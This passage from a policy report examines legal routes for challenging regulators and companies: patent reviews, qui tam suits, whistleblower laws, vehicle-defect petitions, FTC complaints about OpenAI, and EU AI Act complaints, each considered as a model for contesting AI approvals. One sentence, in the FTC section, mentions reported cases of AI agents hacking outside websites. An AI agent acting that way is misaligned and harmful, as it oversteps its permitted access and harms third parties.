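In October 2025, the office also proposed writing limits on reviews into a formal rule (USPTO, *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, 2025). The office would refuse a review if a court or another tribunal had already upheld the same claims, or if a court was likely to rule first. Challengers would have to give up arguing elsewhere that the invention was old or obvious. The director could make exceptions in "extraordinary circumstances". The proposal drew more than 11,000 comments, and the office sent a final version to the White House for review on 22 July 2026 (Fish & Richardson, *USPTO's Proposed IPR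 Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*). White House officials then held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents (Law360, *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*). The rule was still not final on 15 October, when the Innovation Alliance urged the administration to finish it (McDermott, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*, 2026).

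The office mainly argues that repeated challenges make "even extremely strong patents" unreliable, according to an announcement reproduced in Finnegan's *USPTO Advances Proposed Rule Governing Inter Partes Review*. An owner who wins one review must still pay to defend the next one, since the result binds only the challenger who lost and its close associates. C4IP adds that a small company's patent may be the only asset left after it closes, and that investors will pay less for an asset that a large rival can challenge at any time. Squires also wanted a presidential appointee to be accountable for decisions to open cases. He wanted to end the suspicion, which he calls unfounded, that judges opened cases to give themselves work.

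Google replies that nobody should be able to rely on an invalid patent, however old it is. Congress set a nine-month limit for post-grant review but no age limit for inter partes review, so Google argues that the office has invented a deadline Congress left out. The deadline also protects the patents most likely to cause trouble, since a Federal Trade Commission investigation found that patents held by firms whose business is litigation were nearly 14 years old on average.

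The office has a good case against repeated challenges. A 2018 study cited by C4IP found that 56% of Apple's petitions attacked claims that Apple had already challenged. But the age rule blocks even the first challenge anyone makes to an old patent. Most petitions are not follow-ups either. The USPTO's own study found that 35% concerned a patent that an earlier petition had targeted.

The courts did not settle who was right. In January 2026 a federal appeals court turned Google down in a two-page order (Wallach (2026), in *In re Google LLC*), relying on its recent rejections of similar challenges. According to Google's petition, the court had declined in one of those cases to decide whether the office was exceeding its powers, because Congress had left decisions on opening a review to the director and shielded them from appeal. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear Google's case,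 according to Brachmann (2026), in *SCOTUS Heeds SG’s Call to Deny Google’s Challenge of PTAB Settled Expectations*. Its refusal leaves the practice in place without endorsing it.

The office has since eased its restrictions on petitions. In September 2026 Squires refused 15% of petitions for discretionary reasons. He still does the first screening himself, but since 16 November the judges have again assessed the merits of the petitions he lets through. Squires and Duffy attribute the lower refusal rate to challengers adapting to the director's criteria. That is plausible, but it also means that the rate does not count companies that have stopped filing because they expect to lose.

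An agency can therefore close most of a challenge route, and partly reopen it, without any change in the law. A company can still dispute a patent's validity when the patent's owner sues it, and the office has continued to favour post-grant review because those petitions are filed before anyone has relied on the patent for long. The EPO could not have closed most of its own route by refusing oppositions case by case, because European law requires it to examine every admissible opposition.

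### What an AI opposition would need

The EU's AI Act may allow oppositions. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies (the certifiers), expressly including decisions on certificates they have issued. It does not specify who may appeal. The European Commission's 2021 draft would have given an appeal to "parties having a legitimate interest", but the final text has no such phrase. Outsiders could argue that the procedure must be partly for them, because a developer seldom has reason to appeal against a certificate it has just received. That argument may fail, since the article sets no filing window, grounds or deadline, and a certifier could design its procedure only for its own customers. High-risk systems are also usually self-assessed, in which case there is no certifier's decision to appeal against.

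Going further means reasoning by analogy from patents, and the analogy is weaker at some points than at others. Opponents would first need a decision to challenge. A certificate or permit would do if the authority published what it had approved and for which uses. An accepted safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would be better. An opponent could challenge a single step of it, much as a rival challenges a single claim in a patent. The Senate's draft bill would be a poor basis for opposition because a release that nobody blocks goes ahead without a decision.

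The European grounds for opposing a patent would apply fairly well to AI approvals. An opponent could argue that the system fails a safety requirement for an approved use, that the published file omits too much for an expert to check it, or that the developer offers the system for more uses than the authority examined. Withholding test results would be a sensible fourth ground. Neurologists who wanted dosage advice removed from a chatbot's approved uses could rely on the first ground. If they succeeded, the chatbot would stay available for its other approved uses, just as an owner keeps a patent that has been narrowed.

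Evidence would be harder to get than in a patent case, where the patent and the prior art are both public. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but the developer may call a bad answer a fluke or say it has since changed the model. The authority would have to keep a copy of the approved version and run the opponent's tests on it many times. It could treat internal records as courts treat trade secrets, letting the opponent's outside lawyers and experts read them but not the opponent itself. The law might also have to override terms of service that forbid the tests an opponent needs to run. Opponents could test an open-weight model on their own computers, but a successful opposition would not retrieve the copies that other people had downloaded.

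The European timetable would be too slow for AI. An opponent who files on the last day gets a first decision about 28 months after the grant. A patent may still have most of its life ahead of it by then, but an AI developer would often have already replaced the model under review. A shorter filing window could close before opponents had enough evidence, because much of the evidence against a chatbot appears only once many people have used it. Patent opponents can work within nine months because prior art already exists on the day of the grant and a diligent rival can find it in that time.

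If an opposition applied only to one model version, a developer could end it by releasing an update. One solution would be to attach the opposition to the safety case instead. If the developer replaced the model, the opposition would then continue against the new one unless the developer showed that it had fixed the fault. European patent law offers a partial precedent, since outsiders can oppose a patent even after its owner has given it up. For serious dangers, the authority would also need the power to suspend a disputed use while it considered the case. Faults that emerged after the opposition period would require another route, such as a petition or a recall.

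A small AI authority would want some freedom to refuse challenges. The EPO assigns at least three examiners to each opposition and completed about 2,900 in 2025, a workload that few new regulators could handle. But with discretion as broad as the USPTO director's, officials who disliked the procedure could refuse most challenges. The law could instead list the permitted reasons for refusal and let a court review each refusal, though this would lead to more litigation.

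Even a well-designed opposition procedure might attract few users. Opponents challenged 8.5% of European patents in agriculture and food in 2025, but only 0.5% in digital technology. If AI companies were equally reluctant to oppose each other's approvals, challenges would have to come from people with less money and less technical knowledge.

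## Qui tam suits: private persons suing for the government

Contesting an AI system takes time and money, and most people who could do it would gain nothing by winning. The US False Claims Act gives some of them a financial reason to sue, because a private person who sues a company for cheating the federal government, called a relator, keeps part of the money recovered. Relators need not have been harmed themselves, because the Act in effect assigns them a share of the government's claim. Congress passed the Act during the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union army, and strengthened the incentives for relators in 1986. Settlements and judgments since then total more than $85 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

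### From sealed complaint to reward

Suppose a vendor sells a veterans' hospital a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Under the contract, the hospital pays only if the chatbot gave harmful dosage advice in less than 1% of test conversations. The vendor finds a rate of 9% in its tests but reports 0.8%, and collects $4 million over a year. An engineer at the company has seen both figures.

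The engineer's lawyer files a complaint under seal, which means the court keeps it secret, even from the vendor. The government receives a copy and the evidence, and then has at least 60 days to investigate. Judges often allow much longer. Investigators can demand the original test logs, which the engineer may have had no right to copy.

The government must then decide whether to join the case. If it joins, its lawyers take the lead. If it declines, the engineer can continue alone, but the government can still step in later for good cause and ask the court to end the suit over the engineer's objection. The Supreme Court has ruled that courts must grant such a request in "all but the most exceptional cases" (quoted by Judge Branch in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, 2026).

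To win, the engineer or the government has to show that the vendor's claim for payment was false, that the vendor knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. The contract makes the last point fairly easy to prove here, but it would be much harder if the vendor had only promised that its chatbot was "safe".

A vendor that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the chatbot was worth $2 million less than the hospital paid, the tripled damages would be $6 million. If the government joined the suit, the engineer would receive 15–25% of the recovery, or $0.9–1.5 million not counting penalties. If the government declined, the engineer would receive 25–30%, or $1.5–1.8 million, partly to make up for the greater risk and work.

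### What the suits recover

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, beating the record of 980 set a year earlier. Settlements and judgments in all False Claims Act cases exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record, and more than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Much of this money came from suits filed in earlier years, so dividing it by 1,297 would not give the value of a typical case.

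TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, an analysis from a group that supports relators, puts recoveries in cases that the government declined at $2.29 billion, or 42.9% of all qui tam recoveries. Most of that sum comes from two judgments that are still on appeal, $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Without those two, declined cases account for only about $0.4 billion, or 12% of the remaining recoveries. The share also varies a great deal from year to year, and in 2022 it was 59.8%.

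These totals don't show how much a relator gains from government help, because the government presumably joins the strongest cases, which would do better anyway.

Relators were awarded about $330 million, or 6.2% of qui tam recoveries, although their usual minimum share is 15%. TAF Coalition attributes the gap to the judgments on appeal, for which no relator has yet received an award. Leaving out the two largest of these judgments raises relators' share only to about 10%, so other awards were probably still pending too.

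Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion. Qui tam suits recovered $553 million from defence contractors and $306 million from everyone outside health and defence. A suit over an AI system sold to a tax agency, for example, would therefore fall into the smallest category. The closest existing cases may be those against contractors that knowingly broke the government's cybersecurity requirements. These also concern technical promises that a buyer cannot easily check, and the Justice Department continued to pursue them in 2025.

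### Danger is not enough

The engineer has a case because the vendor lied to obtain public money. The engineer could win even if no patient had been harmed. If the vendor had truthfully reported the 9% and the hospital had bought the chatbot anyway, there would be no false claim, however many patients followed bad advice.

If the vendor sold the same chatbot only to consumers and printed the same 0.8% on its website, more people might be at risk, since they would use it at home without a nurse nearby. But they would pay with their own money, so the engineer could not bring a qui tam suit under the Act. Customers might sue for deception, and the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general might act, but the engineer would have no claim to a share of the proceeds.

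A company can also be liable for causing somebody else to submit a false claim, so the engineer might be able to sue if a private clinic used the chatbot and billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The engineer would have to connect the false test result to the clinic's bill for a consultation, which is harder than connecting it to an invoice for the chatbot itself.

A successful suit also leaves the product on the market, because the court awards money and does not order a recall. In the first example, the hospital could switch the chatbot off as soon as the government told it about the complaint, but the vendor's other customers would not learn about the complaint while it was under seal.

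A recent suit over vaccine data is a close parallel to one over an AI vendor's false test results. Ventavia, which ran three of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, hired Brook Jackson in September 2020 to oversee them. She complained to her supervisors about breaches of the trial's rules and, after about two weeks in the job, to the FDA. Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued in January 2021 and eventually alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data, that the agency would not otherwise have authorised the vaccine, and that the government's purchases therefore rested on fraud.

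The government at first declined to join the suit, but later asked the court to dismiss it. It argued that Jackson's claims had no merit and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the litigation would burden the agencies involved. The federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the dismissal on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (Willett, 2026). The ruling rests on the government's right to end a suit brought in its name, so it doesn't establish whether the data were sound. Jackson's separate claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation also failed, because she had not adequately alleged that the law protected her complaints or that the company knew of any protected activity.

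A relator suing an AI vendor could face the same obstacle. A government that had promoted a chatbot to millions of veterans might not want a court to examine whether the vendor had deceived the government. The power to dismiss helps stop weak suits, but the officials who hold it work for the same government that bought the product.

### May private persons sue for the government at all?

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused her employer and related companies of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes to increase the payments they received. The government declined to join her suit. Five years into the case, the defendants argued that qui tam suits violate Article II of the US Constitution, which deals with the president's powers. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle agreed in 2024. She held that relators are officers of the United States, whom the president, a court or the head of a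 department must appoint, but that "Zafirov appointed herself", as quoted in the National Law Review.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. Branch wrote for a unanimous panel that a relator is not an officer because an officer must hold a continuing position. A relator's job lasts for one case and pays at most once, and no other relator can take it over. An independent counsel, a kind of special prosecutor whom the Supreme Court had treated as an officer, was different because a successor could take over if the first one resigned.

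The court did not decide whether relators exercise the kind of significant authority that officers have. It also sent two other arguments back to the lower court. The defendants argue under the Vesting Clause that only the president has the power to enforce the law on the nation's behalf. They also argue under the Take Care Clause that the president has too little control over relators to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The decision in Jackson's case weakens the second argument more than the first, because the government seems to have a good deal of control over relators if it can end a suit it has already declined to join.

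In 2023 Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there are "substantial arguments" against the constitutionality of qui tam suits. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote only that the court should consider "the competing arguments" in an appropriate case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gave 30 November as the deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the September ruling. The court had not taken up the case by early December. Another law firm, Mintz (2026), considers a review less likely now because every appeals court that has ruled on the appointments argument has rejected it.

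Another case may resolve the constitutional question first. Janssen is challenging the $1.6 billion judgment against it partly on constitutional grounds. The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, heard the case in March and then referred it to a mediator, so a settlement might leave the question open. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) also points to an appeal in the Fifth Circuit, where two judges have urged the court to reconsider its old ruling in favour of qui tam suits. The Justice Department still defends such suits.

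If the challengers eventually win, the government could still bring its own suits under the Act. But relators could no longer pursue cases the government has declined, and those cases matter most when officials are too busy or too embarrassed to act.

### Suits built from public data

The record number of filings is due in large part to people who have never worked for the companies they sue. The Justice Department calls them "data miners," people or companies who look for signs of fraud in public government data, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ launches FOCUS initiative to triage data miners* (2026). A data miner might compare loan records with payroll figures and sue firms that seem to have invented employees. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports from department figures that data miners have filed nearly half of all qui tam suits since 2024. Lawyers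 interviewed for the article believe that most of these complaints involve AI, but the department's count covers all data miners, whatever tools they use.

The Act's public disclosure bar limits suits based on public information. A court must normally dismiss a suit if the news media or certain government sources, such as federal audits and hearings, have already disclosed substantially the same allegations. The suit can still go ahead if the government opposes dismissal or if the relator is an "original source", which usually means someone with independent knowledge that adds something material to what was disclosed.

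*Artificial Intelligence, the False Claims Act, and the Public Disclosure Bar* (2023) explains that some courts apply the bar with a formula, X + Y = Z, where Z is the fraud and X and Y are the facts from which one can infer it. The bar applies only if both X and Y were public. In the hospital example, X is the 0.8% that the vendor reported and Y is the true rate of 9%. Suppose an outsider obtained X through a freedom-of-information request. X would be public, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that an agency's written reply to such a request counts as a government report. But if nobody had disclosed Y and the outsider discovered it by testing the chatbot, the bar should not apply.

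Relators who rely on a language model to find the fraud may have more trouble showing that their knowledge is independent, because the model has learned from public text and often cannot identify where a particular point came from. The 2023 article on the website of the law firm Wiley advises relators to combine AI output with their own evidence, and advises defendants to find out early whether a relator used AI.

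On 30 April 2026 the Justice Department announced an initiative called FOCUS, under which it will give priority to data miners who can find fraud "that would otherwise go undetected". In March, President Trump had ordered the department to promote sound qui tam cases about federal benefits and review them promptly, as Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) recounts. In *DOJ's FCA Data-Miner Focus Raises Compliance Stakes*, the defence lawyers Thomas, Moss and Drill (2026) interpret FOCUS as a sign that the department needs to sort strong suits from weak ones. An article on LexBlog (2026) suggests that FOCUS may also help defendants get weak suits dismissed early.

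Defendants complain mostly about cost. Scott Marrah, a defence lawyer, told Bantz that allegations which once filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, and every page takes time to rebut. He also described a client that the government subpoenaed after misreading data that made the company look unusual. The investigation seems to have ended once the client explained the figures. Other lawyers fear that a data miner with outside funding would be less willing to drop a case. Neither side has published figures on how often data miners' suits succeed, so it is hard to tell whether these suits mainly involve real fraud or statistical oddities.

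### Protecting insiders without paying them

An insider who reports a dangerous model, rather than a false claim, may have no protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal law generally protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing, although some industries have their own statutes. California's general whistleblower law is strong, but it covers only reports of legal violations. Suppose a company's tests show that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release was illegal, that law would not protect an employee who warned the government. California has since added protections for some workers who report catastrophic AI risks.

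Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. LawAI notes that employers in most places can still ask for similar promises, and that even an unenforceable promise may frighten people into silence.

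The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address both problems. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Employers could not make staff waive these rights, and an employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Grassley also led the 1986 effort that strengthened qui tam suits, but his AI bill offers whistleblowers no reward.

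The bill would cover the consumer chatbot, which the False Claims Act does not, if the danger were serious enough. However, it would at best put the engineer back where they were before reporting. An engineer who expects colleagues to shun them or future employers to turn them down could still have good reason to keep quiet.

### Three ways to pay for evidence about AI

The simplest extension of qui tam would be a law that rewards people for proving safety statements false, even if the government didn't buy the product. The engineer could then sue over the 0.8% on the consumer website. The government would have lost no money, so there would be no damages to triple, and the law would need to set a penalty, perhaps a percentage of the product's revenue. A company could reduce its legal risk by publishing fewer figures and vaguer promises, so the law would work best alongside a duty to publish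 test results, like the one in the House draft on AI audits. The law would also face the same constitutional dispute, because private persons would still be suing for the government.

A regulator could instead pay for information and bring the case itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. This avoids the main objection in Zafirov's case, because officials decide whom to sue. After the dispute over OpenAI's contracts, lawyers for current and former staff wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and an AI programme would need an agency that can fine developers for unsafe models. If officials chose to do nothing, the engineer would get no reward and could not pursue the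 case alone.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical arrangement, "fine-insured bounties", for enforcing law in general. The law sets a fine for each offence, and the first person to prove the offence in court collects the fine. Everyone must carry insurance to cover these fines. An AI developer might need cover for a $500 million fine before training a large model. Its insurer would have a strong reason to inspect the laboratory and charge more for careless work, and the fine would be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. The insurer's inspection would resemble a pre-release review, but a private company with its own money at stake would carry it out.

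| Arrangement | What the person has to show | Who takes the developer to court | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | A knowingly false claim on federal money | The relator or the government | Usually 15–30% of the recovery |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Retaliation for a protected report | The employee, over the retaliation only | None, only compensation |
| Law on false safety statements (possible) | A knowingly false statement about safety | The relator or the government | A share of a fixed penalty |
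| Regulator-paid reward (exists for securities) | Information that leads to a penalty | The regulator | A share of the penalty |
| Fine-insured bounty (proposed) | Any offence to which a fine applies | The bounty hunter | The fine |

Nobody has tried fine-insured bounties on AI developers, and the insurance may be the weakest part. Insurers price car insurance using records of millions of past crashes, but they have no comparable record for dangerous AI. They might refuse to cover anyone against a fine large enough to deter a catastrophe, which would amount to a ban on development. A rich developer might treat a fine small enough to insure easily as a business expense.

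### Opportunists, delays and leaks

Rewards will lead some people to bring weak cases for the money. An AI agent could put a million questions to every popular chatbot, compare the results with the published safety figures and draft a complaint about each difference. Many of the differences would be innocent, since error rates depend on how the tester words the questions and which version of the model answers. Most such suits would eventually fail because a defendant is liable only if it knew of the falsehood, but the developer would still have to pay its lawyers. A new law could reduce the problem by requiring some evidence of knowledge at the start, such as an internal test report. This would favour insiders, who are also the most likely to know about a real lie.

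The second worry is that insiders will wait to report. Under the False Claims Act, the engineer's reward grows with the hospital's loss, so reporting after three years could pay more than reporting after one. Waiting is risky because once one relator has sued, the Act bars others from suing on the same facts while that suit is pending. An engineer therefore has more reason to hurry if colleagues have seen the same test report than if no one else has. With a medical chatbot, patients could be harmed while the engineer waits. A fixed penalty would remove the gain from waiting, and a law could also shrink the reward over time. The SEC can already pay less to a whistleblower who delayed unreasonably.

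Leaks are a greater concern with AI than with false diagnosis codes, because the evidence might include a model's parameters or instructions for getting it to design a weapon. The seal helps at first, because only the court and the government see the complaint. After lifting the seal, the court might still have to keep parts of the complaint secret. Since 2016, federal law has also let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, and LawAI recommends a formal reporting channel at an agency with experience handling sensitive information.

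Fine-insured bounties are the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. A bounty hunter who stands to collect $500 million could afford a large bribe to an employee for internal files, and no official would supervise how the hunter handled the evidence. The law could deny the bounty to anyone who obtained evidence illegally, but rival hunters would still have a motive to collect as much confidential material as they legally could.

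## Petitions and complaints to regulators

An engineer who knows that a chatbot is dangerous, but cannot point to a false claim on public money, can still write to a regulator. This costs little money and does not require a lawyer, but the engineer receives no reward, and the agency decides what happens next.

People use the word "petition" for three kinds of document with different legal effects. The first is a request for a decision that the law requires the agency to make, usually with reasons if it refuses. The second is a complaint, which gives the agency information that it may file without replying. The third is an open letter, which people write as much for the public as for officials, and which nobody has a duty to answer. The coalition letter urging President Trump to publish his framework for model reviews was an open letter, so it was not a challenge.

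### The right to an answer about a car

American vehicle law gives petitioners an unusually clear right to an answer. Anyone may ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect. Staff study the petition, search the agency's complaint records and may ask the manufacturer for data. NHTSA must tell the petitioner within 120 days whether it grants the petition. If it refuses, it has another 45 days to publish its reasons in the government's official journal.

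Granting a petition opens a defect investigation, which may or may not end in a recall, as NHTSA (2023) explained when it took up one petition. Besides safety, the factors the agency weighs include its priorities and its chances of winning a lawsuit, according to its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), which concerned an earlier request to recall Teslas.

In *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to recall all Tesla cars* (2023), Costas Lakafossis, an engineer and accident investigator in Athens, argued that driving a Tesla conditions people to mistake the accelerator for the brake. The cars often slow down without the driver pressing the brake, so drivers lose the habit of moving their foot to it. Eventually a driver who is parking feels the car slow, assumes the accelerator underfoot is the brake, and pushes it hard. Lakafossis wanted a software change that would make drivers press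 the brake before the car could stop fully or go into reverse.

He wrote to NHTSA on 21 March 2023. The agency numbered the petition DP23001 and refused it on 18 March 2026, taking about nine times as long as the law allows. NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) gives several reasons. Other makers of electric cars use similar controls. Staff found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory among some 2.26 million Teslas, and in those collisions the cars had responded properly to their drivers. Staff also knew of no evidence that the software change would have prevented such accidents.

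Lakafossis's theory was that drivers press the wrong pedal and the car responds to it, so the finding that the cars responded to their drivers' inputs does little to refute him. The small number of collisions is a better reason for refusing his petition. But the petition did lead NHTSA to request information from Tesla and check his theory against vehicle data, which would have been very difficult for him to do from Athens.

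A petition blaming Tesla's electronics for sudden acceleration took even longer. NHTSA opened the case in June 2023 and rejected the petition on 4 December 2026, according to *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026). Investigators thought driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, probably caused the incidents they reviewed. NHTSA had already rejected a separate petition from Lakafossis, who had tried to explain why drivers make that error.

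### How often the agency is late

These two cases took unusually long, but NHTSA often misses its deadlines. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that 26 of 27 sampled defect investigations from 2018 and 2019 (96%) had missed their time limits, as had seven of eight sampled from 2021. Both samples mix petitions with other investigations, so these figures are not the rates for petitions alone.

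The petitions in the earlier sample had been open for 339 days on average. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still unfinished when the auditors counted, so the final average may be higher. The only petition in the 2021 sample took 175 days. One petitioner waited 695 days for a refusal.

NHTSA staff told the auditors that they had too few people and too many letters, that manufacturers asked for extensions, and that managers wanted more time to word refusals tactfully. NHTSA published its refusals within 45 days of making them, but by then most of the work was done. The law does not treat a petition as granted if the agency misses the 120-day limit, so being late has few consequences for NHTSA.

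A petition still gets more attention than a complaint. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints and opened only 88 investigations, partly because manufacturers often started a recall before an investigation was needed. Most people who complained could not expect a published decision about their concern.

### One refusal and one new rule

In November 2025, Kevin Clouse asked NHTSA to investigate the mechanical door releases on 2022 Tesla Model 3s, about 179,000 cars. His own Model 3 had caught fire after a head-on collision, and its electronic door controls had failed. He could not find the mechanical release and had to climb out through a rear window (Kovac, 2026, *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*).

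NHTSA refused the petition on 22 July 2026, 240 days after receiving it, which is twice the legal limit. In *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026), the agency accepts that a hidden release could trap people in an emergency, but its staff had found only one matching complaint, about Clouse's own car. Clouse had also argued that the release broke the federal standard on door locks. NHTSA replied that the standard does not specify where a release must be or how it must be labelled.

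A Silicon Valley engineer had also petitioned that month for a new rule requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all vehicles. NHTSA granted this request and announced the decision in the document refusing Clouse's.

The two decisions can be reconciled because a defect case needs evidence about particular cars, while a rule can address a general risk. Clouse's petition covered only the 2022 Model 3, and NHTSA counted complaints about only those cars. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Bloomberg had linked at least 15 deaths to Tesla doors that people could not open after a crash, but that count was not limited to the 2022 Model 3. Someone who petitioned against a single version of a chatbot could have the same difficulty, because most of the evidence might concern other versions.

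The new rule would not help people who already own the cars. NHTSA told Kovac that it had only begun gathering information and had not decided to issue a standard. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, does not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030. Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* criticises the agency for refusing Clouse's petition on a technicality while conceding that the problem justifies a rule. The refusal mattered to existing owners because a defect investigation could have led to a recall of their cars.

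### Two complaints about OpenAI

Nine days after Lakafossis wrote to NHTSA, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington, complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) quotes extensively from OpenAI's account of GPT-4's risks to argue that the model was biased, deceptive and dangerous to privacy and public safety.

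CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4 and to require an independent assessment before any future release. It also asked for a public system for reporting incidents and new rules for generative AI. If the FTC had agreed to all of this, it would have created something close to an approval requirement for one company, under a law written to stop unfair and deceptive trade.

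CAIDP (2023) told the FTC that it had not received even an acknowledgement of its complaint. It sent further evidence on 10 July. Three days later, 15 weeks after the original complaint, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had issued a formal demand for information to OpenAI, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The demand concerned privacy, data security and risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations.

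CAIDP considered the FTC's investigation the one it had requested, and the investigation covered some of the same subjects as the request. But ChatGPT was already famous, and the FTC might have investigated without CAIDP's request. In November 2023 CAIDP was still urging the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards. The FTC never ordered the halt on releases that CAIDP wanted, and by October 2024 OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-4o.

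On 29 October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, filed its own complaint. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices, and of supplying other companies with the means to commit them. EPIC asked for an injunction, stricter consent requirements, continuous testing, and the deletion of biased or improperly obtained data and models. The demand for deletion had precedents, since in 2021 and 2022 the FTC had made companies delete algorithms built on improperly collected data.

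On 30 September 2026, 23 months after EPIC's complaint, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions recent cases of AI agents hacking outside websites but not EPIC's complaint. If those cases prompted the investigation, the complaint may have made no difference.

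The FTC does not have to tell people who complain whether their evidence was useful, so outsiders can judge a complaint's influence only by comparing its date and subject with those of the FTC's actions. The agency has been more open about requests for new rules since 2021, when it dropped its position that it had no obligation to respond to them. A group that wants rules for AI therefore has a better claim to a reply if it files a separate rulemaking petition than if it adds the request to a complaint about one company.

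### Complaints and alerts under the AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, if they have grounds to believe someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the article sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a reasoned decision. Under European data protection law, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the data protection authority has not reported on progress or an outcome within three months. A user whose objection concerns personal data may therefore do better to complain under that law.

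Postponing the high-risk duties also limits what people can complain about. A rejected job applicant, for example, cannot yet use Article 85 to enforce those duties. The bans on certain uses of AI, however, already apply.

Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets companies that build their own AI systems on a general-purpose model ("downstream providers") complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. For example, a German firm that builds a triage assistant for hospitals could complain if the developer of the underlying model withheld documentation that the Act requires it to share. The firm must identify the developer, describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks the developer broke and explain why. Article 89 sets no deadline for a response, and it does not let a patient or neurologist worried about the assistant complain.

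Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to agree. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but does not have to. The experts could recognise a danger that ordinary users would miss, but needing a majority may slow them down when the evidence is new and disputed.

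These routes have little history. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the members first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, no alert was publicly known, nor any complaint under Article 85 or 89.

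### Why courts rarely force an agency to act

In the early 1980s, prisoners awaiting execution in Texas and Oklahoma petitioned the FDA to act against the drugs used for lethal injections, arguing that it had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA refused, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

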